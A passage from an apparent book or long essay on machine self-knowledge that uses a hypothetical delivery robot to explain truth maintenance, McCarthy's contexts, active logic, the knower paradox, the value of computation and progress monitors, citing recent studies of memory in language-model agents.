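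Keeping the reasons for each belief also helps when the robot has detected a problem but not its cause. Suppose it assumes that the west lift works, then that its press of the button registered, then that Mike is in. After five minutes no lift has come. A simple program would withdraw its latest assumption, that Mike is in, which has nothing to do with the problem. A truth maintenance system traces the contradiction back to the first two assumptions and records that they cannot both be true. In a small puzzle of de Kleer's with three two-way choices, trying every combination takes 24 slow calculations. Undoing the latest choice after each failure takes 14, of which eight are easy to avoid, most by consulting the records.

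### Keeping more than one set of assumptions

Doyle's system holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so the robot cannot easily compare a plan that assumes the lift works with one that assumes it doesn't. De Kleer dealt with this by labelling each belief with every minimal set of assumptions from which it follows.

Let *U* be the assumption that the website is up to date, *R* that nothing has gone wrong since the robot's last ride, and *K* that the third-floor corridor is clear. The website and the ride each support the belief that the lift works, so its label is

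*{ {U}, {R} }*

To reach room 312 by the lift, the robot also needs the corridor to be clear. The system takes one set from each premise's label and combines them in every possible way. The belief that the robot can reach the room therefore has the label

*{ {U, K}, {R, K} }*

When the robot reads the notice, the system marks *{U}* as contradictory and deletes every set that contains *U*. *{R, K}* remains, so the robot keeps the belief. If the robot then hears that the lift stopped after its ride, the system deletes that set too, which leaves the label empty.

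A label also shows how easily a belief could be defeated. *K* is in both of the original sets, so a blocked corridor would defeat the belief however much evidence the robot had about the lift. This helps the robot choose what to check when it can check only one thing.

With *n* assumptions there are 2*ⁿ* possible combinations. De Kleer still thought the method practical for about 1,000 assumptions, because the system stores only the smallest sets of assumptions and most contradictions involve only a few. The method suits problems that require many solutions. When one solution is enough, it takes extra work to stop the system from exploring the rest, so Doyle's version is probably enough for a robot that follows one plan and replans when it fails.

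### "Why do I believe it?" and "Why don't I?"

McCarthy objected that these systems keep pedigrees, but "not in the form of sentences that can be used in reasoning". They also lack routines that look at the pedigrees and produce such sentences. De Kleer deliberately separated the reasoner from these records, because reasoners that made decisions from them without informing the truth maintenance system tended to miss conclusions or repeat work. In his design, the system treats each belief as a symbol without internal structure, and the reasoner may refer only to what a belief is about, not to its justification.

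However, although the robot will correctly stop believing that the lift works, it cannot reason that it took three other facts from the same website that morning and should check those too. De Kleer's own fault-finding program for electronic circuits needed explicit access to the assumptions behind its predictions. When a prediction failed, the program used them to narrow down which component was faulty, and the best next measurement was the one that would reveal most about the unverified assumptions.

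Printing the reasons would not be enough either. Schubert's example is SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's early program that conversed about a simulated world of toy blocks. It could explain its actions but, in Schubert's view, did not really understand its explanations.

To answer "Why do I believe that the west lift is working?", the robot needs a mental action that reads one justification and puts it in awareness as a sentence:

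*Reason(Works(WestLift), Listed(WestLift) ∧ UpToDate(Website))*

One step is usually enough. If the robot doubts that the website is up to date, it can ask the same question about that belief, following one line of the pedigree without bringing in all 39 ancestors. It can also summarise the pedigree in a single sentence, such as "Everything I believe about the lifts today comes from the website", which gives it a good reason to look for another source.

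"Why don't I believe it?" is harder because there may be no justification to read. The answer depends on what the robot finds:

| What the robot finds | Its answer about the west lift | What it can do next |
|---|---|---|
| It believes the opposite | The lift's display says it is out of order | Take another route |
| A justification that has failed | The website may be out of date | Look at the lift |
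| A rule that would give the belief, with a premise missing | I would believe it if I had seen the lift move | Wait and watch |
| Nothing, after a limited search | I know of no evidence either way | Ask someone |

The robot can retrieve the failed justification only because the system keeps records for beliefs that are out. To find a missing premise, the robot has to work backwards from the belief through its rules, which can take a while, so it should do this only when it needs the answer. The last row gives the result of a search, and the belief could still follow from something the search missed. Proving that it couldn't would raise the same difficulty as proving that one doesn't know a telephone number.

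### The journal

A truth maintenance system describes only the present. De Kleer notes that Doyle's version offers no way to return to an earlier state. If Mike asks at noon why the robot took the ramp at ten, and the lift is now known to work, the robot's current beliefs contain no good reason. It needs the journal of physical and intellectual events on McCarthy's list, which lets it refer to its past beliefs, observations and actions. Part of it might read:

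- 10:02. Read the website: west lift in service.
- 10:02. Concluded that the west lift is working. Reasons: the listing; the website is up to date.
- 10:05. Read a notice in the lobby: website not updated since Friday.
- 10:05. Withdrew the conclusion about the lift.
- 10:06. Decided to take the ramp. Rejected: going to look at the lift.
- 10:19. Arrived at room 312.

The entries about beliefs and decisions are as important as the physical ones. If the journal recorded only the readings and the arrival, the robot could say that it was late but not that it was late because it chose the ramp instead of quickly checking the lift. Rejected options belong in the journal because the robot cannot learn from a choice if it has forgotten the alternative. The journal should also include sensor faults and the times when the robot was switched off, which it needs to know to answer questions like Mike's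 about missed calls.

An agent can also use a journal of mental events to notice wasted effort that it couldn't see in any single step. McCarthy wanted the theorem-proving program SNARK to be able to observe that it was slow "because I keep proving equivalent lemmas over and over". Each proof may be correct, so the repetition is visible only in a record of several.

People can't keep a journal like this. They do not choose what their memory stores, and once they know how something turned out, they often misremember what they expected. A program can, because it can read its own state and storage is cheap. Suppose the delivery robot writes ten entries a second, each of 200 bytes. That is 288,000 entries in an eight-hour day but only about 58 megabytes, or 14 gigabytes in a working year. Recording can therefore be automatic and nearly total. (The people in the building may object to a total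 record of their conversations, which is a better reason to leave something out than lack of space.)

A robot can't recall everything, because with room for 20 sentences in awareness it could take in less than 0.01 per cent of that day's entries. Keeping recall separate from storage means that a poor choice about what to recall does no permanent damage. *Pull* (2026) applies this separation to language-model conversations. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, determine what stays in the working context, and the system can restore any turn in full.

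### Finding the right entry

The most reliable way to find an entry is to follow a link to it. If the belief about the lift links to the 10:02 reading, the robot can find the belief's source without searching. For other questions, it needs an index by time, place, person and task. To answer "What went wrong last time I delivered to Mike?", for example, it searches for entries with Mike as the recipient and a failed step.

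Searching by similarity of wording or meaning is much less dependable. *MEMTIER* (2026) tested a memory system for language-model agents on 100 questions about past conversations. For 96% of the questions that drew on several sessions, the two highest-ranked entries did not contain the answer. The system answered 35% of all questions correctly, and 55% when the researchers supplied the right sessions directly. Better search would clearly help, but the small model that read the entries still got many questions wrong when it had the right sessions.

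*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes a system with separate stores for different kinds of question. It keeps a timeline of events, a graph linking people and things, and a set of documents for lasting facts such as preferences, and it searches all three by meaning and by exact words. It also links its answers to the source records, which gives the agent a simple record of where they came from. This is more useful than asking a language model for its reasons afterwards, since the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer.

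### Memory that arrives and memory the agent asks for

In a language-model agent, the surrounding software can search stored memories and insert what it finds, or the model can have a search tool and decide when to use it.

*SemaClaw* (2026) gives reasons both for having the software insert relevant memories before a task and for having the agent search for them during it. Inserting them beforehand lets the agent see established constraints from its first step, rather than after violating one. Searching during the task can find information whose relevance nobody could have predicted at the start. For the delivery robot, "Mike has asked for no deliveries before ten" should arrive with the order. The robot can look up what happened the last time the ramp was wet when it is considering using the ramp in the rain.

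Letting a model direct the search can improve the results. *MemRetriever* (2026) compares this approach with a fixed search on LongMemEval, a test of questions about long conversation histories. The fixed search, which returned the five entries closest in meaning to the question, led to an answer score of 0.772. When a model planned the search with tools, the score was 0.828 with Qwen3.7-Max and 0.834 with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek found all the needed entries among its top five slightly less often than the fixed search did (81.4% against 84%), but its answers were better. It also used fewer tokens on average (355 against 472), so having less clutter in the retrieved text may have helped.

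This comparison doesn't test the main weakness of requested memory, because every question in it triggered a search. An agent at work may never search, or may stop too soon, like Khan and Lipizzi's agents, which read their store only once. *HEAMS* (2026) lets researchers measure that weakness separately by keeping the memory system the same and changing only the strategy for calling it, for example from fixed automatic calls to calls the model chooses to make.

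An agent can also combine these routes. The agent in *AMA-Bench* (2026) automatically receives the entries closest in meaning to the question, judges whether they are enough and searches further if not. In a sample of 200 questions, it followed links between entries for 10% and ran a keyword search for 23.5%, typically to count events over a long record. It judged the automatic entries to be enough for most questions. Relying on the agent's judgement is a weak point, because an agent that wrongly thinks it has enough will not search further.

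Another combination keeps a short index in the window. Zhang and colleagues describe coding agents that use "skills", which are stored instructions for particular jobs. The software automatically inserts only the skills' names and descriptions, and the agent opens the full text when a skill seems relevant. The delivery robot could likewise keep the sentence "I have a record of earlier deliveries to this office" in its window, which would take up little room and give it a reason to look up the record.

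### What agents do with inserted memories

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measured whether automatically inserted memories change what an agent does. The agents used tools to handle customer support, computer operations and personal errands. For example, a user might agree to a refund amount in one session, and the agent had to pay it in a later session without being told the amount again. The agents completed none of these tasks without memory, but between 55% and 100% of the easy ones with it.

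In the hardest version, the fact changed between the two sessions and the agent needed the latest value. The table shows the range of success across the three kinds of work for GPT-4.1 mini, the study's main model.

| What the software inserted | Tasks completed when a fact had changed |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts of earlier sessions | 95–100% |
| Entries closest in meaning to the task | 35–70% |
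| A summary rewritten after each session | 70–100% |
| A list of facts in which new values replace old ones | 75–100% |
| The list of facts and the closest entries | 50–80% |

Searching by meaning did badly because it returned old and new values together with nothing to show which was current. Adding those results to the list of facts made the agent do worse than it did with the list alone, because they brought back values that the list had replaced. Full transcripts avoided this problem by keeping events in order, but they used the most tokens. Agents using them also succeeded just 60% of the time on one set of tasks that required combining several facts. When Mishra and Mishra tried other models, search by meaning scored from 30% to 95%, while the stores that overwrite old values stayed at 70% or above.

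The agent often failed to use a correct memory even after retrieving it. In 55 of the hardest tasks, the search returned the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true failure rate is probably somewhat lower than the measured 45%, because the automatic check missed some cases in which the agent used the value in a different format. Still, a designer who measures only whether the right memory reached the context window will overestimate how much it helps.

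### When an old memory comes in unasked

A inserted memory that an agent did not ask for can introduce a mistake into a task it would otherwise have done correctly. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tested this by giving four small models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) a tool with the right answer and a stale note with a wrong one. Without the note, they answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. With even the plainest version of the note, the smallest model did significantly worse. The other three resisted that version but did worse when the researchers made the note more plausible, and making it look newer increased the harm. Larger models may resist better, but the experiment shows that access to an authoritative source does not protect an agent that trusts its notes more.

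Users can also bring in stale beliefs. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which later information makes a stored memory invalid. Models often accepted the outdated fact when a question assumed it. They also had trouble recognising that a change in one fact should undermine others, as Doyle's system does for the lift.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a truth maintenance system for this purpose. When new evidence arrives, the system uses a language model to judge which memories it replaces, then applies a fixed procedure that follows the recorded links to everything that depended on them. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address becomes "superseded" and a belief that rested on it can become "needs verification". The system deletes nothing, because the old address still correctly answers questions about where the user used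 to live. It also leaves alone memories that only resemble the outdated one. If the delivery robot used a system that worked by similarity, it might drop its beliefs about the east lift when the west lift failed.

The full system gave three wrong answers on 300 test questions. It gave eleven without the step that follows the links, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test also favoured the system, because people had supplied the links in advance and every case had the same short chain of dependent memories. It did not show how an agent would reconstruct such links from ordinary text. An agent that records its reasons when it forms a belief would have much less to reconstruct.

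Automatic insertion can also make a memory seem better supported than it is. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) is a study of this effect. Suppose the robot reads the notice about the website, writes a summary of the morning and later saves a tip based on the summary. A search may return all three, which then look like separate pieces of evidence. With pedigrees, the robot can see that they all come from the same notice.

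A related problem arises in systems that rank memories partly by how often the agent has used them. If the software counts inserting a memory as use, any memory it happens to insert will rank higher next time and be inserted again. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) avoids this loop by raising a memory's rank only when the agent deliberately recalls it.

The delivery robot's software should automatically give it only short, current facts relevant to the order, each with its date and source, and replace old values with new ones. The history should be available through a search tool. Before the robot does something hard to undo, such as leaving the parcel with a stranger because of an old note about Mike's assistant, it should check the note against the directory.

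### Which doubts to keep in awareness

Nearly all the robot's beliefs are uncertain, so noting the doubt beside each one would double the contents of awareness while adding very little information. Most doubts can stay in the pedigree. The robot should keep a doubt in awareness if forgetting it is likely to lead to a bad decision before something else reminds the robot of it.

Let *p* be the probability that the belief is false, *S* the loss the robot would avoid in that case by remembering the doubt, and *h* the loss from keeping the note in awareness for the rest of the task. The note is worth keeping if

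*pS > h*

and no check would settle the matter for less than the note costs. Suppose that *h* is 2 units for a typical delivery, and compare three beliefs:

- The west lift is working. There is a 10% chance that this is false, but the lift's display will show a fault before the robot gets in, so remembering the doubt saves only about 2 units. The expected saving is 0.2, and the robot should leave the doubt out.
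- Mike is in. The robot has seen only the light under his door, so the chance of error is 30%, and a wasted trip loses 10 units. The expected saving of 3 would justify a note, but a phone call costs 0.5 and settles the question. The robot should phone.
- The parcel is not fragile. The robot assumed this because it saw no label. The chance of error is only 5%, but careless handling could lose 100 units, nobody in the mail room knows what is inside, and no alert will go off until something breaks. The expected saving is 5, so the doubt should stay in awareness until Mike has the parcel.

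The robot should store the doubt in the same sentence as the belief, as in "the parcel is not fragile (assumed: no label seen)". If they were in separate sentences, new information could push the doubt out of working awareness while the belief remained.

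## Observing the whole mental state, and knowing when to stop

A belief's pedigree lists its premises, but it can't include an assumption that the robot never put into words. Suppose the delivery robot has only ever worked on weekdays. It believes that reception is open and that Mike is in his office, both on good evidence from earlier deliveries, but today is a public holiday. No pedigree mentions working days, so a truth maintenance system has no premise to withdraw. To find the mistake, the robot has to consider all its thoughts about this delivery at once and look for an assumption they all depend on.

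In his list of self-observations, McCarthy wanted a robot to be able to regard its entire mental state up to the present as a single object, which he called a context.

### Stepping outside a context

McCarthy's *Notes on Formalizing Context* introduced the relation *ist(c, p)*, which means that the sentence *p* is true in the context *c*. He also wrote *c : p* to assert *p* while in *c*. For example, Holmes is a detective in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories and a Supreme Court justice in the context of US legal history. McCarthy gave examples like these instead of defining context, and thought some contexts, such as that of a conversation, are too rich to describe completely.

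If the robot believes *ist(c, p)*, it can enter *c* and use *p* as an ordinary premise. If it then infers *q*, it can leave *c* and conclude *ist(c, q)*. McCarthy's worked example concerns toy blocks, but a letter and a parcel will do. A small theory of stacking contains the rule *on(x, y) → above(x, y)* and never mentions time. The robot's other sentences do mention situations, and one of them is *on(Letter, Parcel, S0)*. The robot can still use the rule:

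1. It forms a context for the situation *S0*. Inside that context, its belief shortens to *on(Letter, Parcel)*.
2. It enters the context, where the stacking theory holds, and infers *above(Letter, Parcel)*.
3. It leaves the context and puts the situation back, which gives *above(Letter, Parcel, S0)*.

This keeps the sentences in awareness short while the robot works on a problem that doesn't depend on time.

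The robot is always inside some outermost context, which McCarthy called *c₀*. Anything it believes without qualification is true in *c₀*, so it can step outside and describe that belief from a new context, *c₋₁*:

*c₀ : Open(Reception)*

*c₋₁ : ist(c₀, Open(Reception))*

This step is useful when the new context drops an assumption of the old one. Otherwise, the second sentence is only a more elaborate version of the first. McCarthy's example is the assumption of gravity built into words like "on" and "above". People imagined weightlessness long before space travel, but not easily. Jules Verne, for example, thought that travellers to the moon would feel a pull towards the earth until a turning point, and then suddenly a pull towards the moon.

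On the public holiday, the robot can reason in the same way:

*c₋₁ : Assumes(c₀, WorkingDay) ∧ Holiday(Today)*

It then needs a rule for deciding which of its old beliefs to keep. McCarthy proposed defaults for moving sentences between contexts, and a simplified one would be

*c₋₁ : ist(c₀, p) ∧ ¬Ab(p, c₀) → p*

The robot keeps a sentence from the old context unless something is abnormal about it. If the designer has marked sentences about opening hours and people's whereabouts as abnormal on holidays, the robot keeps Mike's room number and drops its beliefs that reception is open and that Mike is in. It doesn't have to discover each mistake separately. The operation also needs little room, because a single sentence can refer to *c₀* while the thousands of sentences that *c₀* covers stay in main memory.

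McCarthy also suggested using contexts for the reasons behind beliefs. In his example, an outer sentence records that he believes George Bush is president and why, while an inner context contains only the assertion. The delivery robot could likewise plan with "Mike is in" and keep "because there is a light under his door" in the outer context. Any conclusion it brings out of the inner context would need its own pedigree. Pedigrees would then be expressed as sentences, a feature McCarthy found missing from truth maintenance systems.

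The proposal lacks a rule for when the agent should step back and examine its beliefs as a whole. McCarthy called this "entirely an open subject", although in *From Here to Human-Level AI* he counted the ability to do it among the requirements for human-level intelligence. A crude trigger might be enough for the delivery robot. If Mike doesn't answer his phone, one belief is probably wrong. But if the corridor is also dark and reception has locked its door, all within ten minutes, the robot's beliefs probably share a mistaken assumption. A monitor could count unrelated surprises and raise an alert at the third.

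### Looking changes what is there

A description of the robot's whole mind is out of date as soon as the robot believes it, because the description is a new belief. *Languages with Self-Reference II* (Perlis, 1988) gives the example of an agent with only two beliefs, *A* and *B*. If it comes to believe that it has only two beliefs, it has three, and the third is false. "I have at least two beliefs" would have stayed true. Observing itself can do the robot more harm when its working memory is small. If that memory has room for 20 sentences and is full, adding "I am aware that the hatch is open" may push out "the hatch is open".

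Active logic, the successor to step logic, deals with this by making the current time part of the reasoning. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* explains why an agent can't record everything it doesn't know at the present moment. There are infinitely many sentences it doesn't know, and each time it recorded that it didn't know one, it would change the set of beliefs it was describing. The agent can therefore only know which sentences it didn't know a moment ago, when it last looked.

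Suppose the delivery robot is sure to hear of any cancellation at once. It can have the rule

*Now(i) ∧ ¬K(i − 1, Cancelled) → ¬Cancelled*

where *K(i, p)* means that the robot knew *p* at step *i*. If it has no record of a cancellation, its reasoning takes three steps:

| Step | What the robot believes, besides the rule |
|---|---|
| 100 | *Now(100)* |
| 101 | *Now(101)*; *¬K(100, Cancelled)* |
| 102 | *Now(102)*; *¬Cancelled* |

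Suppose Mike cancels at step 103. The robot has to give up *¬Cancelled*, but its record that it was ignorant at step 100 stays true. The dates let the robot keep a history of its own mind without constantly correcting it. But it has to update its belief about the present time at every step, from *Now(t)* to *Now(t + 1)*. The University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* suggests thinking of a step as about a tenth of a second, after which the contents of working memory pass into the history.

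*On the reasoning of real-world agents* gives deadlines as one of the original reasons for this design. In a standard puzzle, Dudley has to save Nell from an oncoming train, and each second he spends planning leaves one second less for the rescue. Suppose reception closes in five minutes and the delivery robot spends two minutes finding a route that takes four. If its planner treats thinking as instantaneous, it will accept the route and the robot will arrive a minute late. Moving *Now* forward by the two minutes spent planning lets the planner detect that only three minutes remain, which is too little time for the route.

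### Sentences about their own knowledge

An agent that reasons about what it knows can also run into paradox. Let *G* be a sentence meaning "The robot does not know *G*." If *G* were false, the robot would know *G*. But nobody can know something false, so *G* must be true. The robot can follow this argument and so come to know *G*, which makes *G* false.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this paradox of the knower in 1960. Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, describes it as a purified form of the surprise-examination puzzle, in which a teacher promises a test on a day that the class can't predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives a formal proof, which shortens to five steps if *K⟨p⟩* means that the robot can know *p*:

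1. *G ↔ ¬K⟨G⟩*, because that is what *G* means.
2. *K⟨G⟩ → G*, because whatever the robot can know is true.
3. By 1 and 2, *K⟨G⟩* would imply its own opposite, so *¬K⟨G⟩*.
4. By 1 and 3, *G*.
5. The robot can know every step so far, so *K⟨G⟩*, which contradicts step 3.

Banning the word "this" would not prevent the problem, because any theory that contains basic arithmetic has a sentence that behaves like *G*. Perlis constructs one by replacing one expression with another in a quoted sentence. A robot needs that ability to understand a remark such as "if you had said John instead of Mr Smith, I would have known who you meant".

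Beliefs can be false, so one might expect belief to be safer. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that it isn't. As Perlis reports the result, an agent that believes a suitable theory of arithmetic will believe every sentence whatever if it also meets four conditions:

- It believes all logical truths.
- It believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a simple "if … then".
- Whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
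- It believes, of every sentence, "if I believe this, it is true".

No real robot fully meets the first two conditions. The fourth needs the most care, because a designer could easily write it in a way that makes the robot trust its own conclusions. It is safer and more useful for the robot to trust particular sources, for example by assuming that a room number listed in the directory is usually right.

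In *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection* (Muehlhauser, 2014), the logician Thomas Bolander named three ways to deal with the contradiction. The first is to adopt a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The second is to apply the principles about knowledge only to some sentences, although it is unclear exactly which sentences are harmless, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The third is to treat "knows" as a modal operator, a symbol that attaches to a whole sentence much as "not" does, in a language too weak to express sentences like *G*.

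Bolander worked on the second approach as a student but now prefers the third, as most researchers do, partly because it often takes less computation. The third approach sorts knowledge into levels, such as knowing a fact and knowing that one knows it. Bolander finds this realistic because children begin to handle knowledge about knowledge at about four and the next level at seven or eight, and adults seldom go beyond the third or fourth level.

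Perlis objects that modal logic avoids inconsistency only because it can express less. When he added the ability to express substitutions, a standard modal logic of knowledge became inconsistent too. The simplest modal logics also can't express "some of my beliefs are false", which a robot has good reason to believe if its pedigrees trace some of its beliefs to an old website. McCarthy expected treating sentences as objects in ordinary logic to be more powerful.

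For the delivery robot, levels and dates should be enough. It makes claims about everything in *c₀* from *c₋₁*, and its claims about what it knows concern an earlier step. These rules don't exclude every paradoxical sentence. But if one arises, the robot can use active logic to detect the direct contradiction and stop relying on the two conflicting sentences, so it doesn't infer that Mike has every telephone number in the building. Bolander suspects that self-reference matters more to the foundations of mathematics than to working agents, and that seems right.

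### Why a program can't run ahead of itself

In the slides on self-aware systems, McCarthy stated a limit that matters more in practice: a program can simulate itself for any given number of steps, but it cannot in general find out in fewer than *n* steps whether it will stop within *n*. The proof, which he did not give there, uses a program that does the opposite of whatever anyone predicts it will do.

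Suppose a designer has a routine called *Predict*. Given any program and a number *n*, it reports whether the program will stop within *n* steps. It is always right, and it always finishes at least 100 steps before the *n* steps are up. The designer now writes another program, *Contrary*, which does the following:

1. It runs *Predict* on *Contrary*'s own text, with *n* set to 1,000,000.
2. If the answer is "it will stop", it goes into an endless loop.
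3. If the answer is "it will not stop", it stops at once.

*Predict* takes at most 999,900 steps. Suppose *Contrary* needs another 50 to fetch its own text and act on the answer. By step 999,950, *Contrary* has either stopped, if the answer was that it wouldn't, or entered the endless loop, if the answer was that it would stop. *Predict* is wrong in both cases, so no such routine can exist. If *Contrary* needs more than 100 steps of its own, the proof needs a wider margin, but the margin needn't grow in proportion to *n*. Without any limit on *n*, the same construction gives Alan Turing's result that no program can determine in every case whether a program will ever stop.

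This limit holds in general, but not in every case. A robot that checks twelve docks one after another knows that it will finish after the twelfth. A faster computer elsewhere could simulate the robot and predict what it will do before it does it. When the delivery robot predicts that it will take the west lift, it relies on its intention, not on a simulation of its own program. The limit matters for open-ended thinking, such as searching for a proof or a better route. The robot often can't tell beforehand whether such a search will end in time, so something other than its foresight has to be able to stop it.

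### Deciding whether to think

Suppose the delivery robot is waiting for the lift and could spend five seconds comparing it with the ramp. Deciding whether the comparison is worthwhile is also thinking and takes time. If every piece of thinking needed an earlier decision to think, that decision would need one too, and the robot would never begin.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed an answer around 1990. They treated a computation as one more action, with a value of its own:

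*value of a computation = expected result of acting after it − expected result of acting now − cost of the time*

Suppose the lift takes 90 seconds. The ramp is equally likely to take 60 seconds or 140, depending on whether someone has blocked it, and the robot could work out which with five seconds of thought. Without thinking, the robot takes the lift, since the ramp averages 100 seconds. If it thinks first, it takes the ramp in 60 seconds half the time and the lift in 90 the other half, an average of 75. Thinking therefore saves 15 seconds on average and takes five, for a net saving of 10. If the ramp took either 95 seconds or 105, the robot would choose the lift whatever it found out, and the five seconds would be wasted. Thinking helps only when it might change what the agent does. The rule for reconsidering an intention is a special case of this.

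Estimating the value of a computation also takes time, as does deciding whether to make the estimate, but the possible savings soon become too small to matter. Suppose comparing routes saves the robot 10 seconds on one trip in ten and wastes 5 seconds on the other nine. If it always compares, it loses 3.5 seconds a trip on average. If a quick test could pick out the right trips, the robot would gain an average of one second a trip, minus the time the test takes, so the test is worth running if it takes less than a second. Deciding whether to run the test could save no more time than the test takes. If that is a twentieth of a second, the robot can run the test every time.

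The active-logic paper *Stop the World! I Want to Think!* notes that Russell and Wefald ignored at least some of the time that planning takes. This is harmless when the test for whether to keep thinking is a short formula, but not for a language-model agent that spends three seconds generating text about whether to think for five. Another weakness is valuing computations one at a time. Checking the queue at the lift might not change the robot's plan, and neither might checking the ramp, even though doing both would, so an agent that judges each check separately will make neither.

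### Watching a theorem prover

McCarthy thought introspection was irrelevant to many intellectual tasks, but that it mattered at least for judging how one is using one's thinking time. In an example from his 2004 notes, a reasoning program, *T*, restarts someone else's theorem prover, *T1*, when too many of *T1*'s intermediate results are redundant. *T* gives it different initial conditions and forbids it to generate sentences of a certain form.

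McCarthy gave no numbers, but a clock interrupt might start *T* every ten seconds. *T* would take the latest 200 lemmas, rewrite each in a standard form so that "A and B" matches "B and A", and count the repeats. If there were more than 120, it would restart the prover. The test would miss some redundant lemmas, since no method can recognise every pair of equivalent sentences in ordinary logic, but *T* needs only a rough measure of wasted effort. A more serious risk is that the restriction blocks the only route to a proof, so *T* should relax it if the second run also makes no progress.

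In McCarthy's other example, the prover SNARK observes that it is slow because it keeps proving equivalent lemmas. Detecting the slowness takes only a clock and a count, but finding the cause takes some reasoning about what the lemmas have in common. The cause is more useful to know because it indicates which form of sentence to forbid. Detecting only the slowness could justify a restart, but the prover might then waste its time in the same way.

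### Noticing, assessing and responding

In the 2000s, Michael Anderson, Donald Perlis and colleagues turned this into a general design called the metacognitive loop. The system keeps expectations about its own performance. When one of them fails, it notes the anomaly, assesses what kind of problem it has, and chooses and carries out a response. Suppose the delivery robot expects to reach the lift in 40 seconds but has not arrived after 80. It notes the delay and finds that its wheels are turning but its position isn't changing, so they are probably slipping. It backs off the wet floor and goes round.

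In one set of experiments, the researchers used programs that learned by trial and error to collect rewards on an eight-by-eight grid, then abruptly changed the rewards after 10,000 moves. An ordinary learner had to unlearn its old habits gradually. Even a very simple version of the loop, which discarded everything it had learned and started afresh when its expectations failed, could recover better from a drastic change. After a mild change, though, most of the old habits may still be good, and starting afresh wastes them. This is why the loop needs an assessment between the alarm and the response. These were small programs in a tiny world, so the results are more of historical interest than a guide to what a modern agent would gain.

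The three stages are still useful for finding where a language-model agent goes wrong. The model that could not dock Andon Labs' robot noted each failure and at first assessed it sensibly, but failed at the last stage because it kept trying to dock. Urging an agent to act differently doesn't reliably fix that stage, and it hardly helped the search agents that Xia and colleagues told to continue.

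A second observer can help, but how much depends on the observer. In the command-line tasks that Wu and colleagues used, reminders from a stronger model helped a weaker one much more than they helped the stronger model itself. This is what we would expect if an agent that has misread its situation tends to misread it again on reflection, but one comparison can't settle the matter.

### When a simple count is better than reflection

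Reflection has two weaknesses as a way for an agent to notice that it is stuck. It uses the same awareness as the work, and it happens only if something prompts it. An agent absorbed in its twentieth attempt may have nothing in awareness that prompts it to stop.

The earlier formula for periodic checks shows how much an agent can lose this way. Suppose an agent gets stuck with probability 0.01 at each step. It loses 1 unit for every step it stays stuck and 5 units for each full reflection on its progress. The best interval between reflections is √(2 × 5/0.01), or about 32 steps, and the average loss is about 0.32 units per step.

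Now let a monitor count steps without progress and prompt a reflection after five. Delay costs 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 units per step, and the reflections that follow real alarms cost another 0.05. If there is one false alarm in every hundred steps, that adds 0.05 more, and running the monitor might add 0.02. The total is 0.17, about half the loss from scheduled reflection. The agent still reflects, but only when it has some reason to think that something is wrong. (These numbers are invented. With one false alarm every 25 steps, the advantage would almost disappear.)

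This works only if the software can measure progress. It can measure the distance to a room, or count tests passed or new lemmas proved. Progress towards understanding why Mike is angry about yesterday's delivery is much harder to measure, and a poor measure will interrupt useful thought or reward the agent for looking busy. For problems like that, the agent has to reflect deliberately, preferably at natural breaks such as the end of a subtask or just before an action it can't undo.

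The delivery robot could manage with four monitors outside awareness:

| What the monitor tracks | When it raises an alert | What the robot should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at one action with the same result | After the third | A different action, or asking for help |
| Time since it last got closer to its destination | At twice the expected time | What is blocking it |
| Unrelated expectations that have failed | At three within ten minutes | Whether its whole plan rests on a false assumption |
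| Time spent thinking about one question | At a limit set by the deadline | Acting on the best plan it has |

The robot may reasonably decide to carry on after considering the first three alerts. The fourth should be harder to override, because the robot's situation can look the same to it whether it is about to find a better route or will never find one, and in either case it would choose to keep searching.

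## Testing whether self-observations are true and useful

A designer can have a good argument for each alert, tracker and reminder in the delivery robot and still be wrong about some of them. A sentence may be false, true but useless, or useful but worth less than whatever it pushed out of awareness. The most direct test is to remove one class of sentences and see what changes.

### Taking a class of sentences away

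Suppose the designer wants to know whether "the battery is at 64%" should always stay in the robot's working awareness. Four versions of the robot each make the same 1,000 deliveries. The circuit that cuts the motors stays on, since the test concerns only what the robot can reason with. The results here are invented.

| Version | Deliveries completed | Trips with a wrong statement about the battery | Trips on which the robot lost track of a blocked corridor |
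|---|---|---|---|
| The battery level is always in awareness | 84% | 2% | 15% |
| The robot can check the level when it decides to | 88% | 4% | 6% |
| The robot has no sentence about the level | 80% | 12% | 5% |
| An unrelated sentence of the same length takes its place | 75% | 12% | 15% |

The unrelated sentence is a placebo, like the one Nabi and colleagues gave their repair agents. It takes up as much room as the battery level, so the nine-point gap between the first and last versions measures the value of the information, while the five-point gap between the last two shows how much taking up that room hurts performance. Keeping the battery level in working awareness is therefore better than leaving it out, but a deliberate check is better still, because it gives the robot most of the information and frees most of the room.

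At success rates around 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 11 percentage points between two versions that make 100 trips each. With 1,000 trips each, chance can produce a gap of about 3.5 points, but a designer will usually need a simulator to run that many trips.

Some sentences will look useless because the events they concern are rare. If the hatch comes open on one trip in fifty, removing its alert will hardly change the average, so the tester should open the hatch deliberately on some trips. Others will look useless because the robot can get the same information another way. It can estimate its charge from the time since it left the dock, so the tester will learn how much it needs the information only by removing both sources at once.

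For the version with deliberate checks, the tester should also record whether the robot checked its gauge, whether the reading was right and whether the robot acted on it, because each failure needs a different repair. The tester needs a separate meter to verify the reading, since comparing the robot's statements with its own gauge would not reveal a faulty gauge.

Counting correct reports isn't enough either. A robot that always reports an open hatch will catch every one. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, deals with this by including sham runs, in which the experimenter changes nothing, and scoring the difference between the two kinds of run:

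*d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)*

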